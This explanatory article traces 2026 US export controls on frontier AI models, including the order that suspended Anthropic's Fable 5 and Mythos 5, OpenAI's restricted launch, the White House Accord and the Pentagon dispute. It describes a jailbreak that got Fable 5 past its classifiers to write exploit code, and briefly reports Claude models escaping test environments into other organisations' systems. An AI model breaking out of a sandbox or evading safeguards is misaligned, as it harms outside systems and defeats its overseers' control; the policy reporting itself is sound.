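# Export controls on frontier AI models and whether states should restrict private developers

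## How a state can restrict a private AI developer

Export controls on frontier AI models require a company to get a government licence before sending its most capable AI systems abroad or giving foreigners access to them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as any other in existence at the time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading ones, and until recently they decided largely on their own what to train and when to sell it. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to take two models off the market.

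Export law is only one way a state can restrict a private AI developer. Lawmakers wrote it for things that cross borders, and much of the difficulty in applying it to AI arises because people around the world can use a model that never leaves the country where it is hosted.

### What there is to restrict

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A legal decision by the audit office of the US Congress, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), describes weights as parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. A developer produces them by running huge amounts of data through large clusters of specialised chips. This training is expensive and hard to hide, and few companies can make the hardware, so a state can restrict a developer by controlling its access to chips before any weights exist. Control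 is harder afterwards, because anyone who has the file can run the model or send a copy to another continent as fast as the connection allows.

Most commercial frontier models are offered through hosted access. The weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and customers send requests over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Hosted access gives a state the most control because one order to one company can cut off a customer, a country or everyone, and the company can restore the service just as easily.

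A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model has to act before the weights are published. After that, anyone can download them, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the state has almost no control. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral in a 2024 report among the developers that had released such models, though not always their most advanced ones. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised gathering evidence and keeping open the option of restricting certain future classes of weights.

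### How export controls work

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or persons without a licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the president to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons and directs the Commerce Department to administer the controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, where each controlled item has a code.

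An exporter checks the item's code, then its destination, recipient and intended use. It may find that it needs no licence, or that a standing exception covers the case. Otherwise it applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, often a presumption of approval or denial. The rules still apply after the item leaves the United States, so sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new holder within a foreign country, can also require a licence. BIS's foreign direct product rules also cover some goods made entirely abroad with American technology or equipment.

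Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, "export" includes any transmission out of the United States and also the release of controlled technology or source code (the program text that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this second kind a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as an export to Canada.

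"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it can pass easily between colleagues. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists reading specifications, conversation and hands-on training among the ways to release it. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule does not cover US citizens, green card holders or certain protected persons, such as refugees.

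Hosted access fits this scheme poorly because the customer receives the model's answers but never its weights or code. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export as long as they could not download it. The June 2026 order treated such access as an export, and lawyers dispute whether the law allowed this.

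BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company what practitioners call an is-informed letter, which tells the company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters, though a broader public rule often follows. Officials can use them to respond to a new danger within days, but other companies have to guess what the government now objects to.

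### Controls before 2026

The American effort began in October 2022, when BIS restricted China's purchases of four types of product in which the United States and its allies led: advanced chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and chip design software. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) identifies China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance as the main reason. BIS updated the controls in October 2023. These controls affected what Chinese developers could build, but left American developers free to train the models they liked and sell access to them.

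In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its preamble warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained using 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS had no direct measure of danger, so it used computing power as a reasonable proxy for performance. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time.

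The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive controlled weights with little difficulty. BIS would presume denial for China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would also presume denial for most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, but companies from top-tier countries could keep weights there in data centres that met strict security conditions. Under these conditions (BIS, 2025), server areas could have no windows, and operators had to restrict an interface to a well-defined API if its data flow was large enough for someone to extract the weights within six months.

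BIS exempted from the weights control any model whose weights the developer had published, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The first exemption follows from a general rule in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which excludes from export control, with some exceptions, technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The second is common sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free to download. BIS also did not restrict hosted access.

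Together these choices meant that an American company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to place the weights with an Indian company in Mumbai, and probably would not have got one. Yet it could have sold the same Indian company unlimited use of the model over the internet, or posted the weights online for everyone, including the Chinese government. The rule guarded against the theft and private transfer of closed weights, and was never meant to keep foreigners from using American AI.

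BIS nevertheless claimed jurisdiction over closed models above the threshold if they were trained on controlled chips anywhere in the world, which would have covered nearly all such models. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this claim abroad, or that foreign developers would even learn of it.

Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. In May 2026, however, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement that it would not be enforced was itself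 a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

Formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in a regulation that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), removed entry 4E091 along with most of the rest. The regulation also tightened controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will rent out computing power above a set amount to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote use of chips into line with the existing limits on shipping them. At the end of 2026, the published rules therefore cover chips and, increasingly, their rental, but no longer include the entry for model weights.

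### From reporting to public ownership

The table lists the measures a state can impose on a developer, roughly from mildest to most severe. Export licences fall somewhere in the middle.

| Measure | What the state requires | Stage it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company discloses its chips, training runs or test results | Mainly training and internal use |
| Pre-release testing | Officials or outside examiners try the model before the public does | The step from internal use to release |
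| Limits on who gets access | Only vetted customers or staff may use the model | Release; internal use, if the limits cover staff |
| Export licences | The company gets permission before an item goes to a foreign place or person | Export; internal use, through deemed exports |
| Approval before release | The model stays in the building until the state agrees | Release |
| Limits on training | The state caps the size, place or pace of training | Training |
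| Public ownership | The state owns the developer or its models and takes the decisions | All of them |

The order is rough because much depends on how an agency uses its powers. For example, if BIS refuses every licence application, the licence requirement is harsher than an approval process that takes a week.

One law can also combine several of these restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule's reporting terms would have required approved operators of foreign data centres to account for the chips at each facility every February and August. Its access terms would have required them to keep people who had worked for the Chinese government or military away from the machines. The rule would also have barred them from training a model above the threshold outside the top tier of countries without permission, which limited where they could train but not the scale of training. A stricter government could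 cap the scale, or require what supporters call pacing (holding capabilities near the level that safety work can handle) instead of racing (developing as fast as possible).

Testing before release can be voluntary, as it formally is in the United States. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the government had finalised a review framework in August 2026, did not plan to publish it, and had apparently left out open-weight models. If so, the omission is strange, because no one can act on test results for those models after they are released.

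An invitation to submit a model for testing can also work much like a requirement to get permission, if the company believes that the government will punish a release it dislikes. This is usually called de facto licensing, meaning that companies need approval to release a model even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, applies the term to the administration's practice in 2026.

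Public ownership is the most severe measure for the company's shareholders, but not necessarily the most restrictive for the technology. A state that takes over a laboratory may well train larger models than the owners could have afforded.

### Using a model and building one

Some of these measures restrict who may use a model, while others restrict what a company may build. People who argue for "restricting AI" often conflate the two, although they address different risks. Limiting access makes sense if the worry is that criminals or foreign armies will misuse a model. It does little to stop developers from losing control of a system they do not understand, because that danger exists before any customer uses it. To address that danger, the state has to regulate training, or at least what the company does with the model internally.

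In practice, a rule that restricts access to a model can also stop development. Suppose a laboratory in California has 600 researchers, 200 of them foreign citizens without green cards, and the government forbids it to give any foreign person access to its newest model without a licence. The order does not mention training, but some of the 200 maintain the code that trains the model's successor, others run its safety tests, and many use the model every day to write software. If the order also covers the underlying technology, a colleague who explains a training method to one of them in conversation may have made an unlicensed export.

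The company can apply for 200 licences and wait, or suspend work on the model until the government relents. It can also separate its foreign staff from the work, which requires separate code and meetings and leaves many projects without the only person who understood them. Each option slows development of the next system, and safety tests stop when the other work does.

Ordinary deemed-export rules depend on the engineer's country, so they may require a licence for a Chinese citizen but none for a French one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, including the company's own employees in the United States, and that the government exempted those employees two weeks later for one of the two models.

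An exemption of that kind lets the engineers go back to work, but it also removes any slowing effect the order had on development. The company may then train a stronger model and use it internally for as long as it likes, while the state controls only outside access to the model.

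## What the US government did to frontier models in 2026

The events behind the June order began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) rates the model above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to get into computers. Within a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had done nearly all of this without human guidance.

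One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the widely used video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but these flaws were real enough that the software's maintainers fixed them.

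Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before attackers got a similar model, which it expected to happen soon. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. It hoped eventually to sell models this capable to everyone, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

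The government widened its own testing within a month. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements with CAISI's parent agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those earlier agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

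### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing it in May. The final version sets 30 days of government access to new models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Most of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. It gives agencies a month to start strengthening government systems, and it creates a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. In section 3, which covers the models themselves, Trump told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above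 which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

Section 3 also required the agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. In the text, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

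Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so a company could still need permission to release a model. Trump had ruled out turning the voluntary framework into a licence, but the government could still use export law against a model, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

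The Congressional Research Service pointed to a different weakness, that a voluntary review misses dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem. It also noted that federal policy had continued to shift away from AI safety, meaning getting models to act on human values, and towards protecting systems from cyberattack.

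### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and intervene when a user seems to be asking for help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from getting dangerous help. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.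 No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but Anthropic warned at launch that some jailbreaks would work.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found a narrower one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. A senior official later declined to confirm or deny this.

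At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

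The government and Anthropic have explained the order very differently. Two days after the order, a senior administration official said that Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the controls, and that its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In this account, Anthropic had not taken officials' warnings about a problem with its product seriously enough.

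Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter. It said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had examined a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, no frontier company could release anything new.

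Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

These tests come from an interested party, but they are specific, and the government has not published a comparable technical case. They make it hard to believe that this jailbreak gave anyone a dangerous new ability. They don't settle whether Anthropic handled the warning badly. Anthropic could be right that the flaw was minor and still have given officials reason to doubt that it would act quickly on a serious one. Officials may also have worried less about what Amazon's researchers had found than about whether a better jailbreak might give users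 access to Mythos, the model underneath Fable's safeguards.

In the same statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a process that was written into law by Congress, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, which made it harder for outsiders to trust either side's account.

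### How Anthropic got its models back

Access to the models returned in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the letter offered no exemption for Fable 5.

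The government knew who would be using Mythos 5 but not who would be using Fable. For safety, it relied more on knowing who the customers were than on the classifiers, even though Fable was the better protected version.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after it had imposed them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four:

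- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
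- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

These can reasonably be seen as some of the conditions for getting the models back, although Anthropic does not call them that and presents them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They go further than the executive order, under which the company could have declined to share anything.

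Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic says the technique had only ever allowed routine defensive work.

Anthropic said in the same post that it was still coordinating with the government over which other US and foreign partners could use Mythos 5, even though export law no longer required it to ask once the licence requirement was gone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

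The episode showed that nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Officials using such a scale could still have acted against Fable 5, but they would have needed to give another reason.

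### What the government told Congress

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was asked about Jassy's reported approach to the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. An is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and Kessler said that none had been required here. The order, which made two models unavailable worldwide, therefore received less review than the government would normally give to a single shipment of controlled equipment.

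The unnamed official had blamed the company's behaviour in June, while Kessler spoke of the model's risks. Both may have played a part, but they would call for different remedies: new procedures if the company was careless, and better safeguards or fewer users if the model was dangerous.

When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is correct, Kessler's answer is awkward for the government. A model can have extraordinarily strong safeguards and still be too dangerous to sell, but the government has not publicly supported that argument with evidence.

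Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, praised Anthropic for cooperating and asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler's answer plainly described de facto licensing. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

Kessler expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases. But when Keith Self, a Republican member, asked about the balance between rules and enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

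### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI had already shown how a company might respond to the Anthropic case. On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, it introduced GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had planned to release them widely right away, but instead offered a preview to a small group of customers. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked for the restriction.

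Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that the administration approved customers case by case. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the request so that intelligence agencies would have time to find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

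Whichever version is right, the government had no finished procedure. The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework and the classified test for deciding which models it covered. OpenAI was already cooperating, two weeks after its main competitor had lost two products overnight.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company agreed to the arrangement as a short-term step and, according to DW, said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch broadly.

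That was 12 days after the preview began, compared with 18 days of controls on Anthropic. OpenAI also avoided having to take a model away from people who had started to rely on it. These differences probably give companies a reason to cooperate next time. The benefit to the public is less clear. Neither OpenAI nor the government has described a danger that officials found during those 12 days, though they might have good reasons to keep such a finding secret.

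### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official replied that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

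The next day the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the document with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Most public information about it comes from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses risks to national security, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly says it does not restrict them after release.

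During the 30-day review, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These requirements are more demanding than the order's word "access" suggests. Like the June letter's limits on foreign staff, a month of restricted access could slow work on the next model as well as delay the sale of this one. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, which shortens the disruption but means a company may have been using a powerful model internally for months before anyone in government looks at it.

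Several practical questions were still open. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that participants were discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, and that no single department or official was in charge of the government's side. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

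The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune. Other companies had no text to read. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it allowed developers to share new models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

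### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, concern had expanded from how people might use AI models to what the models might do by themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The June order did little to address these incidents, because they happened during testing and nobody had misused the models.

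On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to government testing, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

The Accord is two pages long. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the Accord each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, followed by an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive their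 reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

The Accord reaches further in one respect than anything the government had done that year, because it applies while a company is still training a model. It is much weaker in another, because the auditor works for the company, the committee belongs to the company's board, and none of the four layers lets an official delay a release. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

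That preference is hard to reconcile with the events of June. The same administration had stopped two commercial models with a private letter, and its official in charge of export controls had told Congress that he could do it again. The Accord left that power in place, so companies faced both promises that no one could enforce and an export power that BIS could use within hours.

Trump announced a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force met the Accord's six signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first dates for carrying it out. SpaceX is now listed as a signatory in place of xAI.

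By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

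A company can meet the first deadlines by appointing people and publishing a plan. How effective the audits are will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and what happens when they find something wrong. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges remain voluntary and that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

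## The case that the state must have the final say

The Accord's pledges leave a company free to say no. Some officials think that no company should have this freedom once its product matters to national security, and they were acting on that view months before the June order. They appeal to sovereignty, the state's claim to the highest authority over force and security in its territory. Their argument has four steps:

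1. Some AI models now have real military or intelligence value.
2. The state is answerable for the country's security, and a company is not.
3. No state can leave a capability of that weight under private control.
4. The state must therefore be able to stop the capability's development, direct it or take it over.

In 2024, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations, according to an April court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

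Secretary of War Pete Hegseth put the rest of the argument bluntly in a post on 27 February 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces in full. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

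Emil Michael is an under secretary of war, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. In an October interview reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and added that the government had other tools, including the Justice Department. By his account, Anthropic refused to withdraw a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours.

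In Michael's account, the company's offence was its refusal. Kessler had told Congress that the June order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, but Michael's account fits the sovereignty argument better, because if the state must have the final say, a company that defies it is a problem even when the flaw in its model is small.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, is a more careful supporter. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that judges may review claims about national security. He objects when a vendor that the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

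Some writers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a company that won the race to build it would still have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system soon afterwards. It could do that only by overpowering every government on Earth, and governments would probably try to stop a company that was preparing to do so. This is their objection to joining the company one trusts most, as many researchers do in the hope that it will win and use its lead well.

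The claim that states will step in is a good objection to any plan in which a well-meaning company saves the world alone. But it is only a prediction about what states will do, and a government that is certain to step in may still do it badly or too late.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fight over Claude is the best test of the argument so far, because both sides had to defend their positions in court.

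In mid-2025 the Pentagon trusted Anthropic. It had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

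That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but wanted assurances on those two. In emails to Michael, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Surveillance worried him because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

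The Pentagon refused any limit beyond the law. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Michael later complained that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

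The complaint about phone calls is serious if it is accurate, since an army can't wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. The complaint about Venezuela is weaker, because nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders.

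A federal judge later found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. On the sovereignty view, the threats are consistent because the company would not set the terms whether the state commanded it or shut it out.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

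Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Meanwhile, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because a challenge under one of the laws can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing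 how the military gets AI during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, and saw nothing covert about a supplier arguing openly over a contract. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

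She also found that the Pentagon's reasons had changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic then gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

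Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas held that the law's definition requires no bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

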